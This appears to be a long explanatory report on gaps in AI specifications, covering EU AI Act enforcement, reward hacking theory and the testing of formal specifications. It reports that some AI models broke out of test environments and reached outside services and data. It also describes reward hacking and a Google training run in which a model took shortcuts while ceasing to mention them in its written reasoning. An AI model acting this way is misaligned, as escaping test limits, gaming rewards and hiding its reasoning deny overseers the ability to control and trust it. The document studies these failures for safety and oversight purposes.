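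Other lawyers are similarly divided. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models may fall under the Act even if their developers never release them. The law firm Weil, in its guide *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advises that purely internal models are generally out of scope unless they are essential to a product or service or affect individuals' rights. A model that breaks into a company and reaches people's data might meet that last condition.

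The Hugging Face case may be simpler for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on the market, since Arnold and Llerena contrast it with the "unreleased" model. The exemption for testing before release would then not cover Sol, unless OpenAI could show that the test version was a different model. But Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report as giving an "internal-only research model" the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, so the harder question remains for that model. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

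### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and by the end of that month it had sent requests for information to more than 30 developers, covering security, independent testing and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the break-ins. The Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and then sent both companies formal requests. Lawyers were already arguing that the research exemption put the tests outside the Office's authority.

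On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that they could begin in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is "currently assessing the replies". If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales.

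Bloomberg's sources also described a way around the exemption. Even if the Act doesn't cover the research itself, the incidents could show that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The alleged violation would then be the failure to plan properly before the test, rather than the test itself. This argument would be strongest against a company whose models the Act already covers, though a critic could still object that it accepts the exemption and then ignores it.

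One earlier case looks more like ordinary non-compliance. In May, OpenAI models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. If the Commission is right about the law, OpenAI violated the Act, but if the exemption applies, the Act required no report and the case shows a specification gap instead. No court has ruled on the question so far.

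In New York, employers make this kind of decision themselves, and the city often doesn't find out. The Commission can at least demand documents and test its interpretation, but its power has limits. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could respond to a market restriction by saying it had shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests looking instead at the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. It commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

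### In defence of checklists

Checklists are still useful despite these cases, partly because they are cheap. An impact ratio requires only a few counts and a division, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software they built to automate most of the work. Even a small employer can meet a standard like that, whereas a thorough study of how a tool affects every kind of applicant could cost more than the tool.

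A specific item is also easier to enforce than a general duty. An inspector can check whether a company has posted an audit without first deciding what fairness means. The same is true inside a company. OpenAI's testers had a vague feeling and no agreed way to act on it, while the people in favour of the release had numbers. A required sycophancy test with a maximum permitted score would have given the testers a score to cite.

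Finally, a checklist can set a minimum without preventing anyone from doing more. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the New York audit as a minimum set of tests, and they adapted a broader audit of their own to fit it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* proposes that audits cover a company's governance and risk assessment as well as the required figures, because figures alone can't capture the effects of a biased tool. But customers may mistake the minimum for a full examination. An applicant aged 55 who reads a published summary with a ratio of 0.90 could conclude that the tool is fair, without learning that nobody tested it for age bias.

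These advantages depend on somebody enforcing the list, which New York mostly failed to do. They also depend on the items being relevant to the harm, so some engineers prefer to derive the requirements from the possible hazards.

Compliance checklists can also be improved. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk notes that lawmakers responded to a major shift in technology during the negotiations by revising the Act, giving general-purpose models their own rules, and setting up institutions that can refine how the rules work in practice. Uuk therefore rejects the claim that ChatGPT simply exposed an obsolete law. Rules on internal use could improve in the same way. Pistillo points out that California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. According to the Huxiu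 commentary, however, the main disclosure duties in such state laws still begin with deployment.

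## Why optimisation makes an incomplete specification worse

A gap in a specification can stay harmless for years if nothing pushes behaviour into it. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers is bad but gets the highest score because of a gap in the specification. A developer who takes a single answer gets a bad one 0.01% of the time. If the developer draws 100 answers from the same chatbot and keeps the one that scores highest under the same specification, the chance rises to 1%. With 10,000 answers it is 63%, and with 50,000 it is over 99%.

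Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers by repeatedly making them more likely, so it mostly finds the gaps in the specification that raise the score. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer can use any gap that lets one through, even if it doesn't raise the score.

A proxy is the score that a system optimises in place of the real goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In a boat-racing video game, for example, a trained agent stopped following the course and drove in circles to collect bonus items. Researchers have now proved several theorems about when such failures must occur.

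### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a situation in which people care about several things, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them compete for the same limited resources.

Here is a small example. Two quantities, $x$ and $y$, share a budget of 100, and their true value is

$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100.$$

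The square roots mean that each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only $x$. The system starts at $x = 20$ and keeps moving resources from $y$ to $x$, because that always raises its score.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ (not counted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first there is little $x$ and plenty of $y$, so trading $y$ for $x$ raises the true value, and anyone who checked the early results would have had reason to trust the proxy. After $x = 50$, further trades lower the true value. By $x = 80$, the proxy has quadrupled, but the true value is back where it started. The last ten units of $x$ account for almost two thirds of the fall from the peak.

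The loss stops at 10 because $y$ can't go below zero and people can live with none of it. If people valued each quantity by its logarithm instead of its square root, the true value would fall without limit as $y$ approached zero. That is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's opening example, King Midas, since no amount of gold makes up for having no food.

The general version has $L$ attributes, and the proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them. The true value $U$ increases with every attribute, and a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ determines which states $s$ of the world are possible. The main condition is that, for every level $u$, the set

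$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. This holds, for example, when extra units of each attribute become less and less valuable relative to what they cost, as long as the effects of different attributes simply add up and no cost shrinks to nothing.

Under this condition, for any level of true value, however low, a system that pushes the proxy as high as possible ends up at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem covers every continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it counts, and it doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm. The condition is also necessary, in the sense that without it the guarantee of harm doesn't hold for some incomplete proxy.

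Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but these compete for users' attention. If the proxy counts only two of these goals, no matter which two, optimising it for long enough leaves the total across all four lower than at the start.

The assumption about resources matters because counting only $x$ would do no harm if $y$ didn't compete with it. The padded answers in the medical rubric experiments fit the model if the shared resource is the reader's attention, but nobody has tested whether it is. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to its limit, and developers can stop training earlier.

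A proxy that rewards something extra can lead to the same result as one that omits something. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that receives a large reward $M$ at its final goal but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere before it can return. The proxy also gives a small reward for being at a stepping stone on the way. An agent that stays on the stepping stone forever averages $M/20$ per step, which is more than it would average by going to the goal, so the best strategy under the proxy is never to finish the task.

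### Two repairs and what they require

One fix is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that gains in a suitable proxy are then real gains. In the example above, though, this would require $y$ to stay at 80, so $x$ could never rise above 20 and the system could do nothing useful. It is also hard to tell a system to leave many things alone when nobody has listed them.

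The other repair is to keep changing the proxy. People give the system whatever they currently care about most, relative to the resources it uses, and revise the choice as the world changes. In the example, they would count $x$ until it reached 50 and then stop. Each step is an improvement if the system moves slowly compared with the revisions and never destroys resources for no gain. Both assumptions are needed, because a system that jumped from $x = 20$ to $x = 80$ between two inspections would have achieved nothing, and if the system might waste resources, the best worst-case plan is to switch it off immediately. People also have to know that $y$, which they left out of the original specification, exists and is running low.

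### When a proxy cannot be hacked

It would be reassuring to have a proxy that is incomplete but safe however hard a system optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such proxies exist. Let $\pi$ be a strategy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward it earns. A proxy is hackable if there are two strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

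$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In words, some change of strategy looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe. Any switch that raises it gains at least one counted room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true value can't fall.

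But the proxy is safe only if the robot never chooses at random. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9. Switching from the second behaviour to the first raises the proxy score but cuts the true value almost in half.

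Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among all strategies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every pair of strategies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every strategy the same score. Unhackable means that no change in strategy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The result holds because a strategy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums increase in the same direction, they rank all strategies the same way. Otherwise, unless one of them is constant, some small change in strategy raises one and lowers the other.

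A useful proxy can therefore meet the conditions only if it already ranks every pair of strategies correctly, in which case it is hardly incomplete. This remains true if we consider only strategies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only strategies that are nearly free of randomness, because each of these sets still contains a continuous range of strategies. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of strategies is finite, but trained models assign probabilities to their actions and training adjusts those probabilities by small amounts, so the set of strategies is effectively continuous.

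This result is much weaker than it may sound. The definition counts any disagreement between the two rankings, however small and however unlikely a system is to encounter it. It even counts the possibility that a dishwashing robot could solve climate change instead of washing dishes, which would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues say that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite an experiment in which other researchers deliberately built faulty proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five.

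*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a later definition that seems closer to what developers worry about. Under this definition, hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the system's original behaviour, but the strategy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than that behaviour. In the example with $x$ and $y$, this happens whenever people start with some of each.

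### Limiting drift from the original model

Developers can try to stop before the damage starts. Limits on how hard a system optimises are a common proposal, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several versions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model supplies the score, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training objective is

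$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how different their outputs are. The hope is that the reward model is roughly right about text that resembles what it saw in training.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that keeping a trained model close to the original can fail completely as a safeguard. They write the reward as true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding a level $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as $t$ grows, which makes very large errors relatively common. With heavy-tailed error, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful.

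Suppose the trained model behaves normally except that, with probability $10/t$, it writes something whose error exceeds $t$. This adds at least about 10 to its average reward. The table compares the drift this requires when the original model's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is heavy-tailed, and with probability $e^{-t}$, which isn't.

| Error $t$ | How often the model exploits it | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
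|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the distribution of errors has a heavy tail, the model can exploit larger and larger errors more and more rarely, and the penalty for drift disappears. The drift stays at about 10 if the tail is light, however the model exploits the errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the penalty makes true value rise without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high reward. A model that wrote the best of these texts 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, too little to justify a drift of more than 13.

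The catastrophic case is therefore possible, but nobody has seen it in these reward models, and Kwa and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to always find it. A reward with a maximum rules it out. But in the medical experiments, optimising rubric rewards capped at 1 still made the answers worse in the judges' view. The independence assumption is probably the weaker one in practice. When padding raises an answer's score and lowers its quality, error and true value are not independent, so the favourable theorem doesn't apply.

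### A penalty on written reasoning

A recent accident at Google involved a proxy for a model's honesty about shortcuts. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is earning its score by a trick instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally took this reasoning into account.

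The model could reduce this penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared, not to the number of shortcuts. Solution features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

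That comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy preserves a source of information that optimising the proxy would have damaged.

### Treating the specification as evidence

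All these results assume that the system takes the specification as its goal, and the main theoretical reply is that it shouldn't. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, which the system has to interpret in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

The system starts with a list of candidate rewards $r$ and a prior probability for each. It then sees the reward $\tilde r$ that the designer wrote and updates by Bayes' rule:

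$$P(r \mid \tilde r) = \frac{P(\tilde r \mid r)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\tilde r \mid r')\, P(r')}.$$

The term $P(\tilde r \mid r)$ is the chance that a designer who wanted $r$ would write $\tilde r$. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the method assumes designers tend to write rewards that produced good behaviour where they tested them.

In the earlier example, the designer has written "count $x$", and the system considers it equally likely that only $x$ matters or that both $x$ and $y$ do. Suppose first that $y$ never changed during the designer's tests. Then "count $x$" would have worked perfectly in either case, and a designer would have been equally likely to write it, say with probability 0.8. The system therefore learns nothing from the omission of $y$, and its estimate of the chance that $y$ matters stays at 50%.

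Now suppose the tests did let the system trade $y$ for $x$. A designer who cared about $y$ would probably have noticed the damage and written something else, so the chance of "count $x$" under that candidate is only, say, 0.1. The probability that $y$ matters becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 11\%.$$

The meaning of a written reward therefore depends on where the designer tested it. If $p$ is the probability that $y$ matters, a system that maximises expected value maximises $\sqrt{x} + p\sqrt{y}$ by choosing $x = 100/(1+p^2)$.

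| Probability that $y$ matters | Chosen $x$ | True value if $y$ does matter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 13.4 |
| 11% | 98.8 | 11.0 |
| 0% | 100 | 10.0 |

In the first row, the system keeps 20 units of something left out of its instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used risk-averse planning instead of this simple average, and report that it helped to avoid side effects in new environments.

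Assistance games extend the idea from one written reward to a continuing relationship. A person and an AI system act in the same world, and the system's reward depends on what the person values, which only the person knows. The system has to learn this from what the person says and does, so asking a question can be worth more than acting. In the example, with even odds that $y$ matters, the best choice without asking has an expected value of about 11.2. Asking first raises this to about 12.1.

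Economists and lawyers have long studied a related problem. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) uses the term "complete contingent contract" for a contract that specifies what to do in every possible circumstance. People hardly ever write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare rewards with the incomplete contracts that people write instead. These contracts work because people can fill the gaps using law, custom and shared understanding. A human shop assistant would probably have replaced the broken chair in the PolicyBank example despite the written rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can fill gaps in its instructions from the same sources.

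### If the prior is wrong

Somebody still has to write the list of candidate rewards and their prior probabilities, and this is another specification that can have the same gap. If it assigns zero probability to $y$ mattering, the system will choose $x = 100$, as if it had taken the proxy literally. More evidence won't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood of that evidence by a prior of zero. The system also won't ask whether $y$ matters, because a question has no value to it when it is already certain of the answer. A robot whose cameras can't distinguish a wet floor from a dry one can't even represent the possibility that its owner cares about the difference.

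The assumption about designers can also be wrong. In the second case above, the system assumed that a designer who cared about $y$ would overlook the damage with probability 0.1. If that probability should have been 0.6, the right answer was 43%, and the system was far too confident.

The contract view has a similar problem. Law and custom cover situations people have met before, and their rules sometimes conflict. An AI system also has to learn these rules from data, and it can learn them wrongly.

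I don't think the objection makes the approach pointless.

A system that takes its proxy literally ignores $y$ however much evidence turns up later. If its prior instead gives even a small probability that $y$ matters, it can correct itself. Designers can leave room for things they have forgotten without knowing what those things are, for example by giving some probability to the idea that anything that stayed constant during testing matters. But this works only for things that the system can detect and the list of candidates can express, so people still have to look for what is missing from the list.

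## Testing formal specifications

If a specification is a formula, software can help find what it leaves out. A prover can check whether a program nobody wants also satisfies the formula, and a computer can evaluate the formula on examples whose right answers people already know.

IronFleet, a verified system that runs one service across several machines, shows why formal specifications are worth testing. If a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and the service should recognise the copy and not carry out the request twice. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) recount in *DafnyCert* how Fonseca and colleagues (2017) switched off the detection of repeated requests with a small patch, and the program still verified. A bank whose specification had the same gap could send a payment twice even though its software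 had been verified.

Goldweber and colleagues (2024) later built IronSpec, which looks for such gaps with sanity checks, altered versions of the specification and extra proofs. For example, if a program also meets a stricter version of its specification, the original may be missing a requirement. IronSpec found ten faults in the specifications of six verified systems, and each fault let an incorrect program pass verification.

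### How many answers a specification allows

DafnyCert automates the search for one kind of gap. It works on programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier (IronFleet's authors used it too). A Dafny specification has a precondition $P(x)$, which determines the valid inputs, and a postcondition $Q(x, y)$, which determines whether $y$ is an acceptable output for $x$. The acceptable outputs for a valid input are

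$$A(x) = \{\, y : Q(x, y) \,\}.$$

Silva and colleagues classify specifications by the size of this set. The table gives examples for a program that should return the largest number in a list.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | There are valid inputs, and each has exactly one acceptable output | The list isn't empty; the result is in the list, and no number in the list is larger |
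| Weak | Some valid input has several acceptable outputs | The list isn't empty; no number in the list is larger than the result |
| Vacuous | There are no valid inputs | The list isn't empty and has length 0 |
| Infeasible | Some valid input has no acceptable output | The list isn't empty; the result is in the list and larger than every number in it |

"Weak" here describes only the formula. A specification that allows any shortest route between two towns is weak in this sense if two routes tie, even though the people who wrote it would accept either.

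One of the benchmark programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative, so a program that always returns 0 also verifies. If the ladder has a single rung at height 463 and the longest permitted step is 1, the right answer is 462. The benchmark's label for this specification was "strong".

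DafnyCert backs each verdict with a certificate that anyone can recheck. A certificate of weakness contains a second program and an input. Dafny proves that both programs meet the specification, then runs them on the input and confirms that they give different outputs, here 462 and 0. A certificate of strength contains a short piece of code that calls the program twice on the same input, with a proof that the results must be equal. When Dafny reasons about a call, it uses only the specification of the called program and ignores the code inside, so the proof establishes

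$$Q(x, y_1) \wedge Q(x, y_2) \implies y_1 = y_2 \quad \text{for every valid } x.$$

DafnyCert finds the second program by making small changes to the original, such as adding one to a number or swapping two elements, and keeping the versions that still verify. It then uses property-based testing, which generates many random inputs and checks a stated property on each, to look for an input on which a changed version and the original differ. Random inputs rarely satisfy a demanding precondition, such as one requiring a list to be in strictly increasing order, so the tool reads the precondition and builds suitable inputs directly. Without this step, it would have found no valid input for 346 of the programs.

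Silva and colleagues produced certificates for all 3,910 programs they collected from two benchmarks. DafnyCert generated 91.3% of the certificates automatically. The researchers completed four by hand, and a Claude agent produced the other 336 for about $90. The agent didn't have to be trustworthy, because its certificates had to pass the same checks.

The specifications of 3,323 programs (85%) were weak. This percentage can't be generalized to professional software, because one of the benchmarks includes weak specifications on purpose. The errors in the labels are more informative. The benchmark with deliberately weak specifications took its labels from a language model's output, and 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (about 70%) were weak, counting only files with a single program. People labelled the other benchmark, and 19 of the 185 specifications they called strong (about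 10%) were weak.

Most of the gaps were obvious. The crudest change replaces the whole program with one that returns a default value, such as zero or an empty list. This change alone was enough to expose the weakness in 73% of a sample of 404 specifications that the search had shown to be weak.

A certificate of strength doesn't prove that a specification matches the task. "The result is in the list, and no number in the list is smaller" is a strong specification, but it describes the smallest number, so it is wrong if the task asks for the largest. The faulty rounding constant in libcrux was part of a definition that gave exactly one answer for every input. Silva and colleagues also found a program whose specification allowed only one answer, which didn't match the task description. DafnyCert can't detect such errors because it doesn't use the task description.

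### Programs written to defeat the specification

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) test specifications against the original request. They had AI agents write formal specifications for 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. One report was about a plotting library that cut off the top of some histograms. The specification for the repair requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch one. Without the second condition, a box that was far too large would pass.

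For each specification, the repaired code had to pass verification and the original buggy code had to fail. Small changes to the repaired code should also make it fail. Language models acting as auditors then tried to write programs that would verify without doing what the bug report required, and looked for inputs on which the specification didn't match the correct code's behavior. Their successful and unsuccessful attempts became a permanent test suite of more than 16,000 cases.

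This is a better test than random changes, because an attacker who has read the request can target what the specification leaves out. But the agents could see the correct repair and the project's hidden tests while they wrote the specifications. Developers rarely have that advantage, because a new request has no known correct repair yet.

Such specifications also cannot express some requirements. The same method failed on 22 of 266 tasks from a second benchmark, mostly because the task was to rename or move code. The old and new versions of the code computed the same values, and the specifications constrained only values.

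### Examples of right and wrong answers

Another way to test a specification is to run it on examples. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) did this for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Formulas written for a prover don't normally run as programs, so they extended a tool that compiles them into executable code. They then tested whether each specification accepted valid inputs and right answers and rejected invalid inputs and wrong answers.

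In the introductory example, the task is to return the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Fault in the specification | Example that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The list need not be sorted | It accepts the invalid list [3, 2, 3] |
| The answer must be a position in the list | It rejects −1 when the number is absent |
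| Any position that holds the number will do | It accepts 3 for the number 20, which first appears at 1 |

Codeforces publishes its official tests, which makes right answers easy to collect. Good wrong answers are harder to find, so the team took them from the site's "hacks". These are inputs that contestants design to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. When a hack succeeds, the program's output is a plausible wrong answer, caused by a mistake that a careful person missed.

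The agents under test had to write specifications from the problem statements, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

| Model | Accepts everything valid | Also rejects everything invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

Testing only with valid examples would have overrated GPT-5.3-Codex by almost 19 points. Stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are out of date, but tests still need to include wrong answers. The weakness was also specific to writing specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification, and the model could write a correct Python program for 153 of them.

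A specification that passes hundreds of examples can still fail on the next one. Testing also requires an authoritative way to determine whether the answer to each example is right. Codeforces has an official checker for this, but a hospital that wants to formalise its rules on patient records has nothing comparable.

### Translating rules back into English

The hospital has a written document that it can compare with the formal rules. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) used a language model to turn sentences about who may access what into formal rules. A fixed template then translated each rule back into English, and a judge decided whether the source sentence stated it. If the document lets a user see a patient's identification number but the rule grants access to the whole record, the rule is still well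 formed, so structural checks mostly miss this kind of error. In one test, structural checks found 11 of 120 such errors, while back-translation found 109.

The team inserted 650 errors of six kinds, and the judge found 94.6%. On the system's real output for 714 sentences, the full check sent 75 to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 with serious errors. Most of the five it missed differed only slightly from the source, and three had lost a condition. The judge was the same model that had written the rules. A judge from another model family found 24 of the 31, and only 4 were missed by both.

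Some of these successes depended on simple checks that used no language model. The most common error was to leave out a permission or duty and record only that one thing belongs to another. A missing rule can't be translated back, so the judge had nothing to examine. The checks looked for words such as "may" and "must" in sentences that had produced no permission or duty.

Even a correct rule can change when it is exported to the software that enforces it. The access-control software in this study couldn't evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so a direct export would have granted 98 of the 715 permissions at all times. Habib and colleagues recommend leaving conditional permissions out of the export, so that another program has to check them.

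Comparing a rule with its source sentence can't reveal that the sentence was wrong. Somebody has to look at everything the rules allow. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes the full set of requests that a cloud system's access rules permit and summarises it in readable form. If the summary doesn't match the computed set closely enough, the tool shows the exact version instead. In a user study where people reviewed changes to access rules, the tool raised their accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%. An administrator who reads that a rule opens every file in a folder may realise that nobody wanted this, even if the rule matches its source sentence.

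### Amazon's scenarios and question tests

Automated Reasoning checks, a product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), combine several of these methods. A company uploads a document, such as its staff handbook, and the system extracts formal rules from it. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, language models translate the question and answer into values for the variables in the rules, and a logical solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a report that scores how well the extracted rules represent the document and links each rule to the statements it is based on.

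The customer can then test the rules and the translation separately, as AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* explains. To test the rules, the customer reviews generated scenarios that the rules allow and judges whether each should be possible. Suppose the handbook grants parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months. If a scenario shows a full-time employee who is eligible after three months, a rule is missing or wrong. To test the translation, the customer writes a question and an answer, along with the expected verdict. For example, "2 years" of employment should be translated as 24 months, but a poor description of the variable could make it 2 months.

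Scenarios are good for finding rules that are too weak, because they show the reviewer situations that nobody would have thought to ask about. They are less useful for finding rules that are too strict, since situations that the rules wrongly forbid never appear. Scenarios also contain only the variables that the system extracted. If leave depends on the country where someone works and no variable records the country, every scenario will omit it. The question tests are similarly limited, because a verdict of "valid" applies only to the parts of an answer that the system managed to translate, and the system lists the rest separately.

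According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs". This is a best-case figure for verdicts on a chatbot's responses. As worded, it doesn't measure how many incorrect responses the checks approve, which is the more dangerous error. It also doesn't measure how often a company's rules match its handbook or whether the handbook is right, though readers can easily assume it does. If the extracted rules wrongly grant leave after three months, the solver can apply them flawlessly and still approve wrong answers.

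Newer features save customers work but can weaken the tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) introduced automatically generated test questions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a later feature that works out how to change the rules so that they pass the customer's tests. Passing those tests is then no longer good evidence that the rules are right, because the rules were changed to pass them. A careful customer would hold back some questions and use them only after the rules have been changed.

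### Independent sources

Published test answers, like those that exposed Philipp's faulty FrodoKEM routine, can also test a specification if it can run as a program. These answers come from someone other than the specification's author. Running the finished system can also reveal a gap in the specification. Researchers testing C compilers found that CompCert, the verified C compiler, relied on a formal description of PowerPC processors that set no limit on the size of a number stored inside an instruction.

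Where no test answers exist, a specification can be checked against a second formal description. Alastair Reid did this for a family of small Arm processors in *Who Guards the Guards?* (2017). Arm's manual contains a formal, step-by-step definition of every instruction and a set of English rules that should hold overall. One rule lists the only ways a processor can leave "lockup", a state it enters after certain serious errors. Reid translated such rules into logical formulas and used a solver to check whether the step-by-step definition obeyed them.

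Checking Arm's step-by-step processor specification against a short set of rules revealed twelve bugs, two of which affected security. Arm had already tested the specification extensively, and it fixed all twelve. The method worked because the two descriptions differ so much in form that the same slip is unlikely to appear in both. People who disagreed about the processor could also read and debate the rules, which is hard to do with thousands of lines of definitions. However, both descriptions came from Arm, so a shared mistake about what the processor should do could have survived.

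### One model for the specification and the code

Independence is hardest to achieve when one language model writes everything. In the SWE-Proof experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85.0% of the bug reports without help. It resolved between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verifier, when it was given a correct formal specification, but only between 83.8% and 85.6% when it had to write its own specification first.

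Ma and colleagues had language-model auditors examine specifications that the model had written from the bug reports alone. Only 56% passed. Those that failed usually described some of the affected functions correctly but omitted others. Such a specification would do well in most of the tests above, because each of its formulas is correct.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a contest problem together with a C program and asked for a specification, without revealing whether the program was correct. If the program is faulty and the specification is faithful, the proof that the program meets the specification fails. The table shows the outcomes for 903 faulty programs.

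| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, proof fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful specification, proof fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Specification repeats the program's mistake, proof succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Specification too weak to exclude the mistake, proof succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Proof fails, specification hard to classify | 82 | 303 | 116 |
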